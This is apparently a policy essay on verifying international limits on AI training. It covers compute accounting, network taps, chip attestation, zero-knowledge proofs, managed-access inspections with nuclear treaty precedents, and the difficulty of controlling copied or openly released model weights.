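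Inspectors also need suitable chips for the re-run. If they use the developer's own type of chip, its maker may have built in a hidden function that falsifies the result. Simulating the chip on trusted hardware would be about 10,000 times as expensive, according to an expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed. The developer could instead convert the code for a different chip, but then the results would match only approximately.

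Repeating a declared run can give inspectors stronger evidence about it than any available for a declared enrichment campaign, if the results on eight chips hold at scale. It provides no evidence about undeclared runs, because inspectors have nothing to repeat.

### Accounting for the remaining chip time

A developer could declare one run honestly and hide another. To rule this out, inspectors would add up the chip time that all declared jobs required and compare it with the time available. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. The data centre passes if the unexplained time is too short for a violation.

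The more chips an owner has, the more accurate its accounts have to be. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, puts Google's stock in late 2025 at roughly 3 million H100-equivalents. A secret run on 160,000 of them would use about 5 per cent of that capacity, so an error of that size in the accounts could hide the run.

Baker and colleagues propose checking the accounts with power meters and other sensors attached to the chips. Inspectors would look for declared jobs that took longer than necessary, chips that used more power than the jobs required, and unexpected patterns in the readings. To recognize any of these signs, they would need a good model of how fast each job ought to run. An owner could also exaggerate how inefficient its software is and use the spare time for something else. These problems have no complete solution yet, and the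 method would always be imprecise. Baker and colleagues think it is best suited to the early years of an agreement, when a small amount of undeclared computing may be tolerable.

Devices that copy data from network cables, called taps, would provide more detail. Inspectors can use the declared code and data to predict what the chips in a training run should send each other. A tap would record a random sample of this traffic, and inspectors would compare it with the prediction. The comparison could confirm that the chips ran the declared job and reveal a large undeclared one.

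Taps work only if the traffic is unencrypted or the owner shares the keys. The fastest connections run between chips inside a server, through proprietary parts that are often built into the same package as the chip, so manufacturers would have to redesign the hardware to allow taps there. Taps on the cables between servers are easier to install but miss everything that stays inside a server. For a small margin of error, inspectors might need a tap or sensor for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of devices. Each side would also want to check the devices for hidden spying functions. Baker and colleagues list both the taps and the methods for analysing their data as unfinished research.

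### Reports from the chips themselves

An alternative is to have the chips report their own work. The chip register would use attestation to confirm a chip's identity, and a more elaborate version could also confirm what the chip computes. At start-up the chip would check that its firmware has an approved signature. It would then hash the code and data it loads and sign a certificate with its secret key. Baker and colleagues describe certificates confirming that particular code and data produced a model, or that a particular model produced an answer. Inspectors could compare the hashes without seeing the weights.

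Such a certificate proves that a genuine chip ran the stated code, as long as nobody has extracted the key or altered the firmware. The chip must also be unable to run any job without issuing a certificate, or the owner could hide forbidden jobs. The firmware must recognise weights even when the owner has disguised them as other data.

Some of the technology is already on sale. Nvidia's H100 can attest to which firmware it is running, and cloud customers use related features to keep their data hidden from the company that runs the machine. Ansari judges that attestation good enough for an AI agreement still requires research. A frontier training run needs many thousands of AI chips, and an earlier paper he cites found that these protections didn't yet support jobs on several chips at once, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would.

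The security record of such features is mixed. Baker and colleagues report that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. They also cite an Intel report listing 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in comparable technologies from Intel and AMD. Manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in a finished chip's hardware, and replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion. A government with physical possession of the chips could also attack them in ways an ordinary cloud customer could not.

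A separate security processor could avoid some of these weaknesses. Its designers call the approach a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. The processor sits beside the AI chip in a sealed enclosure, monitors the data going in and out, and destroys its secret keys if someone breaks in. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. The designers are confident that some variant will work, but they expect early versions to compromise on security. Ansari quotes their warning that strong physical protection could take several years.

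### Telling training from inference

If a pause allowed inference to continue, inspectors would need to distinguish inference from training, but they might not need to know which model was running or what customers asked it.

Chips communicate differently during training and inference. After each training step, chips share the proposed changes to the weights, called gradients, so that they all continue from the same model. During inference, a group of chips receives a question and sends back text. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* estimates from Google's traffic that a rack equivalent to 100 H100s needs to receive only about 20 kilobytes of text a second. The connections between racks in a training cluster carry about 400 gigabytes a second, 20 million times as much.

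Software can detect such patterns. Ansari reports that classifiers identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, using measurements such as power consumption, network traffic and memory use. The data came from a cooperative setting, and he found no systematic test in which operators tried to disguise their work. An error rate of 5 per cent is also high for routine monitoring. If the software wrongly flagged 5 per cent of innocent jobs, it would raise 500 false alarms for every 10,000.

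Inspectors could instead prevent the communication that training needs. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The gradients for the earlier hypothetical model with 500 billion weights take up a terabyte, so sending them between groups at 100 kilobytes a second would take almost four months. Text for customers would still get through easily. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the more promising methods because it needs only small changes to existing technology and no access to code. But developers can compress the gradients or exchange them less often, as they already do when they train across several sites, so a limit that is adequate today may not stay adequate.

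Inspectors can also recompute some of the outputs. The company declares which model it is serving, taps record questions and answers, and inspectors run a sample of the questions through the same model. The answers should match if the weights, settings and random choices are the same. Prototypes still leave about 1 per cent of output unexplained because inference is not exactly repeatable. The essay's author wants that figure below 0.01 per cent to be confident that this check alone would slow training. According to a later note in the essay, recomputation can probably be made to work, and prototypes might soon be ready.

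Reinforcement learning makes the distinction less useful. In this later stage of training, a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, and generating those attempts is inference. Suppose a developer generates 16 attempts for every one the model learns from. By the rules of thumb given earlier, each token takes 2 × N operations to generate and 6 × N to train on, so inference accounts for 32 of every 38 operations, or 84 per cent of the compute. Most of the chips would be exchanging text, much like chips that serve customers, and slow connections between groups of chips would not stop them.

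However, a company may serve customers with the same weights for weeks, while a developer doing reinforcement learning typically updates them every few minutes. If inspectors recomputed the outputs with the declared weights, their results would stop matching the originals as the model changed. Recomputation is therefore more useful for detecting reinforcement learning than power readings or traffic volumes, provided its error is small enough.

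Records of reinforcement learning are also harder to check than records of training on ordinary text. A developer can commit to ordinary text before the run by handing over a hash of it. In reinforcement learning, the model generates much of the data during the run, so the developer can't hash that data in advance. Negotiators would also have to decide whether the computation used to generate it counts towards a compute threshold. If it doesn't, a developer could leave most of the run's computation out of the total.

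### Proving a fact without revealing the secret

Like warhead inspections, all these checks could expose valuable secrets. Between 1996 and 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on instruments with information barriers, which limit the output to a yes or a no. Such an instrument might check whether an object contains plutonium, whether the mix of isotopes is typical of weapons and whether the mass exceeds an agreed minimum. The inspector has to trust that the instrument has no hidden switch to fake a yes, and the owner has to trust that it isn't secretly storing the readings. A trusted cluster for re-running AI training would raise the same two worries, and it would be far more complicated than a radiation detector.

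In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method in which the instrument never records the secret. The method compares a warhead with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine, such as one the inspector picked at random from a deployed missile. A beam of neutrons passes through the object into a set of detectors. If a genuine warhead would let t neutrons through to a particular detector, the owner secretly preloads that detector with a count of N − t. When the object is genuine, the beam adds about t, which brings the count to about N. Every detector then shows the same total, apart from random variation, so the inspector learns nothing about the design. A fake would make some totals differ from N.

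The owner might load false counts into the detectors so that a fake warhead passes. To prevent this, the inspector chooses at random which set of detectors is used with the reference warhead and which with the object being tested. False counts would spoil the result if they were used with the reference warhead, so a cheat has a one in two chance of being caught each time. After ten rounds, the chance of escaping is less than one in a thousand. In 2016 researchers at Princeton tested the physics on arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes.

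A zero-knowledge proof, a method from cryptography, convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes how developers can produce such proofs for AI. The developer first publishes a fingerprint of the weights, which prevents it from changing them later. It then expresses the whole calculation as equations and proves that it knows numbers that satisfy all of them. Most of the equations concern long sums, because a neural network mainly multiplies and adds. One technique checks a sum of about a billion terms in 30 short rounds. In each round the verifier sends a random challenge, and a developer with a wrong sum would almost certainly give an inconsistent answer.

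Checking a finished proof takes at most a few seconds, and the verifier doesn't have to trust any chipmaker. Producing the proof takes far more computation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report an estimated 500,000-fold overhead on training, an often-repeated figure that comes from Baker and colleagues. At that rate, proving the 90-day run on 160,000 chips in the same time would take 80 billion chips.

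Measurements on smaller tasks give lower ratios:

| Task | Size of model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Processing 2,048 tokens once | 13 billion weights | 803 seconds on one A100 chip |
| One step of fine-tuning that changes a small add-on | 3 to 13 billion weights | 122 to 249 seconds on one A100 |
| Generating text | 124 million weights | Up to 174 tokens a minute on a server without AI chips |

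Xia and colleagues collected these results and reported that the fine-tuning proof takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. For the first row, an A100 at 40 per cent utilisation would need about 0.4 seconds for the calculation alone, so the proof takes almost 2,000 times as long. These tasks are much simpler than frontier training, which may partly explain why the overheads are so far below 500,000. Even with a 1,000-fold overhead, the example run would require 160 million chips, eight times the world's stock.

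The proofs are slow partly because they use exact whole numbers, often 256 bits long, while AI chips are built for rounded numbers of 8 or 16 bits. The developer must also account for every intermediate result. For one fine-tuning step on a 7-billion-weight model, this took 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, so the software had to handle one layer at a time. Because of the rounding, most existing systems prove a whole-number version of the calculation, which differs slightly from what the chips did. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this acceptable for inference but not for training, where the purpose is to verify the actual run.

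*Beyond Training (2026)* rates zero-knowledge proofs of inference as still requiring research. It reports demonstrations only on small models and finds that none of the four vendors it studied sells such proofs. The technology may be improving quickly. Xia and colleagues list a company's claim that it generates 53 tokens a second, with proofs, from a model of 31 billion weights on a single H100, but the claim comes from the company's own blog and has not been peer reviewed.

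A cryptographic proof shows that a declared calculation is correct, but not which chips performed it or what else they did. The warhead test does not have this limitation, because the inspector has the warhead in the room.

In June 2026 Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a way to address both the compute that proofs require and their missing link to the chips. The developer would commit to its data, code and starting weights in advance, and publish hashes of intermediate results throughout training. Network taps would record independent hashes of the traffic between servers, so the developer couldn't invent a consistent record of a run that never happened. Inspectors would demand proofs for a random sample of the work. If a proof takes 1,000 times as long as a training step, proving one step in 100,000 adds 1 per cent to the compute. Sampling would catch a developer who falsified a large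 share of the run but could easily miss a few false steps.

They estimate that preparing for these checks, excluding the proofs themselves, would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights, mostly to make the calculation exactly repeatable. Nobody has built the system, and they expect a usable proof of concept to take about three years. The first version would not cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or models that activate only some of their weights for each token, a design that many frontier developers now use.

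## Getting access to sites that serve companies and armed forces at once

Most checks on what chips have computed require inspectors or their instruments to be inside the data centre. An owner who is obeying the limits may still refuse them entry, because anyone who can confirm that no forbidden training is under way can usually see much more than that.

### Why an honest government may refuse inspectors

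Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, study this problem with a mathematical model of two rival states. State B can try to arm in secret. State A can respond with sanctions, weapons of its own or an attack. Both would save money if B agreed not to arm and A rewarded it for complying. When A relies only on its own spies and satellites, such an agreement can hold if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

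The right-hand side is what B expects to gain by cheating. An attempt to arm costs k and succeeds in a given period with probability λ, and G is how much better off B would be with the new weapons than if the agreement collapsed. The left-hand side is what B expects to lose. S is the most that A can offer B for complying. B loses S if the attempt succeeds, because A then learns of the weapons, or if the attempt fails but A detects it, which happens with probability τ. The factor δ discounts the future.

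If B can arm quickly or would gain a lot from arming, τ has to be high, and A may need inspectors to make it high enough. Coe and Vaynman prove that the two sides could always find an agreement if inspections revealed only whether B was arming. But inspectors may also learn where B's forces are weak. Beyond some level of openness, A would do better to use that knowledge against B than to keep the agreement. A deal is possible only if A needs no more openness for reassurance than B can safely allow.

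Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing UN inspectors, which American officials took as a sign of guilt. Coe and Vaynman attribute the obstruction to Saddam Hussein's fear of being overthrown. The inspectors needed access to his palaces and to the security office that had both concealed the weapons programmes and protected his life. At the time, the United States was supporting plots against him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams.

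Between the world wars, the British Admiralty opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen. The great powers did agree to limit battleships, which spies could count in the dockyards without formal inspections.

Iran restricted access on security grounds in 2026. According to an IAEA (2026) report, it replied to a request in February that past attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards legally untenable. The agency stopped all inspections in Iran that month because of the fighting, and its director general told the board in June that only one had taken place since, at the Bushehr power station. A government hiding uranium could give the same reason, so other states learn little about compliance from a refusal.

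### Comparing AI with missiles, nuclear power and biotechnology

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) use two variables to explain why the problem is worse for some technologies than for others. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how developers produce it, where users deploy it and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which depends partly on its cost. Inspectors have to look more closely when distinguishability is low, and a close look exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement when integration is high.

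| Technology | Telling military use from civilian | Integration | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile silos, since about 1970 | Easy, because they look unlike space-launch sites | Low | Limits that each side checked by satellite |
| Nuclear power | Hard, because the same plants can make reactor fuel and bomb material | Low | Intrusive inspections |
| Biotechnology, since the 1950s | Hard, because a fermenter can make vaccines or weapons | High | A ban without an inspectorate |
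| AI data centres | Hard, because the same chips and models serve both | High | No limits |

The first three ratings come from Vaynman and Volpe, who rated 24 weapons technologies. They forecast that AI will join biotechnology in what they call the "dead zone", where agreements almost always fail. Satellites entered it in the 1970s. They had taken on many more military and commercial jobs, and a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also disable one. American and Soviet negotiators then held three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons but reached no agreement. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections thorough enough to verify a ban could reveal too much.

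The forecast is about AI systems, and the table's rating of data centres extends it. Vaynman and Volpe left components such as microprocessors out of their set, but they expected most of the technologies they excluded to be hard to distinguish and highly integrated too.

Governments may be able to change these ratings. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet military missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s most military missiles were in silos and easy to tell apart from space rockets, so the United States stopped demanding inspections. AI companies could similarly use separate buildings for training and for serving customers, or for civilian and military work.

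A compute threshold also avoids part of the problem because it applies to every large training run, whoever the customer is. Inspectors would have to identify large runs, but not determine which ones are military. Coe and Vaynman mention that governments in the 1930s could similarly have banned all motor vehicles, civilian and military. That would have been easy to check but too costly for the economy. A cap on the largest training runs would cost much less, though inspectors would still have to enter buildings that hold many unrelated secrets.

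### AI companies with military customers

Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less dangerous where civilian firms own the sites and have no part in national defence. AI companies meet only the first condition. By Epoch AI's count, known companies own more than three-quarters of the world's frontier AI chips. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have shared a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion since 2022. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop military uses of AI. Chinese military procurement notices have named DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download.

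The commercial stakes exceed the value of most of these contracts. At about $30,000 each, the 160,000 H100s in the earlier example of a restricted training run cost $4.8 billion. A company that has spent that much to get a few months ahead could lose its lead if a competitor learned how it trains its models.

Nuclear inspectors also deal with companies. A state-owned company runs the reactors in South Korea, and mostly private utilities run those in Japan. But nuclear sites are spread much more widely than AI sites. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 inspections and other field activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations in 190 states. The number of sites is close to the upper estimate for large data centres in 2023, but a handful of American and Chinese companies control most frontier training. An AI inspectorate would therefore need the consent of far fewer owners,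 and each would have much more to lose.

Military and civilian computing are already partly separate. Cloud companies run isolated data centres for the US government's most secret work, and an agreement could exempt them. But a government could then move a forbidden training run into an exempt building, so inspectors would at least need to know how many chips went in.

### Access that governments and companies have accepted

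The usual compromise is "managed access", in which inspectors may enter a site but the host can hide things they don't need to see. Under the Additional Protocol, a state can use it to protect commercial secrets or sensitive nuclear technology, provided the IAEA can still check for undeclared material. The protocol also allows visits at short notice, sometimes as little as two hours. The agency made 183 such visits in 2018, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*.

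Private nuclear companies accepted inspectors after long arguments about industrial espionage. Vaynman and Volpe describe West German fears in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to steal nuclear technology from Western firms. Later that year, President Johnson offered to open American civilian plants to the IAEA to show that safeguards would not put other countries' firms at a disadvantage. His offer excluded activities with direct national security significance. The same exclusion could cover much of the AI industry.

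Uranium enrichment companies worried that inspectors would learn their centrifuge designs, which were both commercially valuable and useful to anyone who wanted a bomb. In 1983 the countries that owned the technology agreed to let inspectors into the centrifuge halls at short notice a limited number of times a year. Inspectors could detect a change to higher enrichment from how pipes connected the centrifuges, without seeing inside the machines.

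The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 extended inspections to an industry with many more products. Its managed-access rules let a host cover equipment, remove papers and log off computers. Inspectors can analyse samples with software that identifies only the chemicals relevant to the treaty, which keeps the rest of a company's formula secret. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, but no state did so in the treaty's first 25 years. Inspectors of AI sites could adopt similar software more easily than the other measures, because the evidence they need is on computers, which the convention lets a chemical plant log off.

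Biotechnology companies never had to accept as much, because talks on an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001. Daley lists disputes over commercial confidentiality, defensive research and export controls among the causes.

Military sites have been open to inspectors too. Under the New START treaty of 2010, Russian and American inspectors could make up to 18 visits a year to each other's bases. They counted the warheads on a missile while a cover hid the shape of each one, and they could use radiation detectors to check objects the host said were not nuclear. The pandemic halted the visits in 2020. Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process in 2023, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. The treaty expired in February 2026.

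Some countries let inspectors into part of their nuclear industry while making weapons in another. India agreed in the 2000s to place 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards. The IAEA concluded that safeguarded items in India, Israel and Pakistan remained in peaceful use in 2024, according to Energy Jobline (2025). This arrangement could be a model for separating civilian data centres from military ones, but it does not limit what happens in the uninspected part.

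### Measuring how intrusive past agreements were

To compare such bargains, Wan and colleagues scored 31 arms control agreements on a single scale from 0 to 100, based on six features: the number of verification mechanisms, how deep inspectors' access goes, whether the inspectors are independent, whether inspections start automatically, what the agreement provides for satellites and other national technical means, and how many stages of a weapon's life it covers. They gave the most weight to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access.

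| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I (1991) | 58.7 |
| New START (2010) | 56.8 |
| INF Treaty (1987) | 53.7 |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | 48.8 |
| Open Skies Treaty (1992) | 36.5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | 18.8 |
| Antarctic Treaty (1959) | 17.4 |
| Seabed Treaty (1971) | 13.8 |

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored an average of 14 points higher than those on low-risk ones, though there were large exceptions, such as biological weapons. Wan and colleagues conclude that political conditions explain these exceptions better than danger does. Treaties between Washington and Moscow scored highest, where both sides had equal reason and ability to demand strict checks. Wan and colleagues think reporting duties and checks triggered by particular events are feasible for AI, but that deep access to models and training data would be much harder to get.

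The scores are a rough guide, because the project came out of a two-day research event in April 2026 and the researchers chose the weights themselves, though readers can change them in the online tool. The Antarctic Treaty's low score shows how much the choice of features matters, because that treaty lets its main members inspect any station at any time. More importantly for AI, the scale measures how much inspectors may do but not how much their inspections expose. The INF Treaty scores highly even though, as Coe and Vaynman explain, American negotiators made it acceptable by limiting continuous monitoring to one missile factory on each side.

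### Whether AI seems dangerous enough

Nuclear inspections were slow to develop, even though governments had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The IAEA opened 12 years after the bombings, the Non-Proliferation Treaty came after 23 years and the Additional Protocol after 52.

Lamberth and Scharre argue in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that governments weigh how horrible a weapon seems against its military value. Most states have given up chemical weapons, but the nuclear powers have kept their far more destructive nuclear weapons because they are so useful. Advanced AI also promises great military value, as well as economic value that nuclear weapons lack. On this reasoning, governments would need to be very frightened of AI before they accepted inspections as intrusive as those for nuclear material.

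So far the evidence of danger is mostly forecasts and limited incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies backed that month's appeal for tools to pace development. Their concern may move politicians, but much less than a destroyed city would. Lamberth and Scharre point out that states have sometimes banned weapons before anyone used them, including blinding lasers and nuclear weapons on the seabed. Giving up a weapon can be easier before armed forces rely on it. But the banned weapons had limited military value, and armed forces are already adopting AI.

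### Separating evidence of compliance from secrets

Daley proposes that negotiators require "filterability", which means that evidence of a state's compliance should be technically separable from everything else inspectors might learn. The state should also be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. The information barriers built for warhead inspections had a similar purpose. Daley applies the requirement to a whole system of checks, in a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China declare all training runs above a threshold.

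The checks proposed for AI differ greatly in how well they would meet this requirement:

| Check | What inspectors need to know | What else they could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | How many are at a site | How much computing power a state could mobilise, and where |
| Records of power and chip time | Whether a large job is missing from the declarations | How often a company runs experiments and how reliable its equipment is |
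| Re-running parts of a training run | Whether the declared code and data produced the weights | The code, data and weights, unless a sealed cluster does the work |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Whether the limits are in place | The layout of the data centre |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Whether a declared calculation is correct | Very little |

Among the methods that need little extra computation, slow connections reveal the least, because inspectors can check cables and switches without seeing any code. Proofs reveal even less but still take far too much computation for a complete frontier run. Harack suggests doing re-runs in a data centre that both sides have verified and that can process secret information without revealing it. Nobody has shown that such a site would be secure against a hostile government.

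Even if each answer is filtered, an adversary could still learn secrets by combining many of them. An instrument that checks a warhead gives one yes or no about one object, whereas an hourly yes or no from each of 1,000 data centres would add up to almost nine million answers a year. Daley warns that an adversary could compare such reports with satellite images, job advertisements and electricity use to work out when a company will finish its next model. The adversary could also store the reports and analyse them later with better AI. Jane Vaynman had argued more generally in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) that technology that improves monitoring can make agreements harder to reach if it also improves espionage.

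Less frequent reports would reveal less, but inspectors would take longer to notice a violation. Daley expects a vicious circle in which fear of spying leads a state to restrict its data, domestic opponents of the agreement use the remaining uncertainty to demand stricter checks, and those checks increase the fear of spying. He thinks filterability and joint testing could slow this process but not stop it. The best evidence he cites for filterability is research that reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, and he says its use against a state adversary is conjecture. Filterability is therefore more useful as a way to choose between checks than as a condition that every check must meet.

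### Letting auditors into the laboratories

Choussat and Khoja (2026), of the Center for AI Safety, think the search for such filters is unnecessary. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, they propose that the United States and China admit each other's inspectors to their main AI companies. The inspectors would work beside the staff, question them and have read-only access to internal messages, code, work logs and records of chip use. Companies already keep most of these records, and many record employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors could use AI to search the records for signs of a violation.

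With this access, inspectors could verify much more detailed limits than they could from the chips alone. They could see whether a company was using AI agents to design new models without supervision, or which abilities it was trying to improve in the later stages of training. They could also identify reinforcement learning, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary inference using network traffic. To find projects outside the known companies, Choussat and Khoja rely on chipmakers' sales records, satellite images and electricity use. These methods have the weaknesses described earlier, especially for smaller sites.

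The proposal relies on the argument that rivals can steal companies' secrets anyway. Employees move between companies, and governments can bribe staff or break into networks. If that is right, Coe and Vaynman's model supports the proposal, since inspectors who learn nothing new can't make the inspected state less safe. The disagreement is then over how much China and the United States already know about each other's AI companies, which outsiders can't measure. But stealing some secrets takes time and may fail, whereas an inspector who could read all of a company's messages and code would get current information every day. That could include details of unrepaired security flaws and military contracts, and the proposal has no separate arrangement for defence work.

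Choussat and Khoja also point out that American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. Those inspectors had much narrower access, and covers over the warheads kept the designs secret. A closer precedent is the American proposal in the early 1980s for inspections "anytime, anywhere" to verify limits on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials later concluded that they couldn't accept the proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would have had the same access to American stealth technology and factories.

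A third party could reduce the risk by reporting only whether a company had complied. Both governments would have to believe that it was impartial and free of the other's spies, and the UN inspections in Iraq give them reason to doubt this. How much access inspectors need also depends on the limit they are checking. They could check a cap on large training runs mostly from chip counts, network connections and samples of past work. A ban on automated AI research would probably require something close to Choussat and Khoja's proposal, because the same chips and software could be doing permitted work. Governments that won't open their laboratories to a rival may have to settle for a cap on large training runs.

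## Controlling a finished model that can be copied

A cap on large training runs does not cover models that developers have already trained. Governments have dismantled some existing nuclear weapons, but dismantling has no direct counterpart for a computer file.

### Dismantling a warhead and deleting a model

When the United States dismantles a warhead, technicians at the Pantex plant in Texas separate its plutonium core from the explosives around it. The country then has one fewer weapon, and the core goes into a guarded store, where inspectors could seal and count it if an agreement allowed it. Weapons uranium can be diluted to make reactor fuel. Under a 1993 agreement, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads, and sold it to the United States for power stations. American monitors checked the dilution at the Russian plants. Anyone who wanted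 to use that uranium in weapons would have to enrich it again.

Deleting a model leaves nothing for inspectors to seal or count. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file. A network link that carries 10 gigabits a second can copy it in about 13 minutes, and the copy works as well as the original.

Inspectors could confirm that a particular device no longer holds the model's weights. In one technique, the inspector fills the device's entire memory with random data and then asks for the data back. If the device returns all of it, there was no room left for anything else. But copies of the weights could still exist on devices that the inspector doesn't know about.

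Inspectors can't prove that a state has no hidden warheads, just as they can't prove it has no hidden copies of a model. But they can estimate an upper limit on warheads, because each one needs its own fissile material and production records show roughly how much the state made. Training records set no such limit on copies of a model's weights, because copying uses nothing up. Someone with one hidden file can run as many copies as their chips allow. Limiting the number of deployed models would therefore require limiting the chips that run them.

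### Weapon designs and stolen weights

The nearest nuclear parallel to a model's weights is a weapon design, because both are information that anyone who has them can copy. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949, but first it had to find uranium, build a reactor and separate plutonium from the reactor's fuel. Libya bought a bomb design from the smuggling network of the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan, but gave up its programme in 2003 without having made any fissile material for a bomb.

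Designs are also hard to delete. Swiss investigators found some on computers belonging to a family of engineers who had worked for Khan. The Swiss government destroyed the files in 2007, then announced in 2009 that copies of some documents had turned up in the federal prosecutor's archive. Governments can tolerate surviving copies of a design because they can monitor the fissile material instead.

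A thief who steals a model's weights is much closer to having a usable product. According to RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the thief then needs only the model's architecture and enough compute for inference. The architecture is the arrangement of calculations that the weights fit into. It is harder to keep secret than the weights, and the thief might be able to work it out from them.

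The know-how for training a frontier model is a better match for a bomb design. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains that this know-how is harder to contain than weights. A company can keep weights on a few secured servers, but its methods are spread across code, documents, conversations and the memories of its staff. As with a bomb design, someone who learns the methods still needs a large physical input, the chips for the training run.

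### Chips needed to run a finished model

Model weights are useless without chips, so controlling chips might limit the use of copied weights, much as controlling plutonium limits the use of copied weapon designs. But running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

A chip like the H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so thirteen can hold the one-terabyte model, but the model also needs working memory for the text it is processing. These chips usually come in servers of eight, so a reasonable minimum is two servers, or 16 chips. That is one ten-thousandth of the 160,000 in the earlier training example. It is also the largest cluster that the treaty proposal of Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep outside a monitored facility. Newer chips reduce the number needed. *Kimi K2.5*, a guide to a Chinese model of about this size, lists eight H200s for a version that takes up 1.09 terabytes.

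Sixteen chips can hold one copy but serve only a few users at a time. By the rule of thumb given earlier, a model that uses all its trillion weights for every token needs 2 × 10^12 operations per token. Chips usually achieve a lower share of their peak speed in inference than in training. At 10 per cent, an H100-class chip performs 10^14 operations a second and produces 50 tokens a second. If an AI agent (a model working through a task on its own) also writes 50 tokens a second, each agent takes up one chip. Many recent models use only a small part of their weights for each token, which reduces the arithmetic but not the memory:

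| Use of the model | Chips if every token uses all the weights | Chips if every token uses a tenth of them |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 16 | 16 |
| 1,000 agents working at once | 1,000 | 100 |
| 10,000 agents working at once | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 million users, each receiving 10,000 tokens a day | 23,000 | 2,300 |

These rough averages leave out busy hours and the compute used to process input. Kimi K3, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also takes more chips to serve than to hold. It has 2.8 trillion weights, according to SemiAnalysis. The cloud company Thunder Compute says the weights take up about 1.4 terabytes in a compressed format, which would fit on 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, but that Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for serving customers.

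So chips limit how widely someone can use a model, but barely limit who can have a working copy. A state could probably hide even the 1,000 chips needed to run 10,000 agents, the case in the table's last column, since they draw only a little over a megawatt. The chips are also reusable. A bomb uses up its plutonium, whereas the same 16 chips can run a different model the next day.

How much computing power a copied model needs to be dangerous depends on how it is used. A government that wanted AI agents to replace thousands of researchers would need a large cluster, but someone looking for security flaws may need very little computing power. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report on an attack on the Firefox browser by GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download. The model used security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to produce working exploits for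 six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

### Open release

Model weights most often spread because their developer publishes them. Moonshot released K3's weights on 27 July 2026, and other leading Chinese developers also publish the weights of many of their models.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It measures the lag with an index that combines results from many tests. The gap on that index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch's October 2025 estimate was three months and 7 points, so the lag has not clearly changed.

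The gap between open and closed models seems to be longer for hacking. Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October 2026. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The institute tested models on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks on company networks. The open model GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, but only matched the older Opus 4.5 in the network attacks. The simulated networks had no active defenders. The institute also warned that open models may not repeat the large jump that two closed models made in April. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

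A treaty that covered only the developers of closed models would therefore lose much of its effect within months. The number of chips needed for a given level of ability also falls over time. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that within a year, models small enough to run on a good gaming computer's graphics card match the performance of frontier models that needed a data centre.

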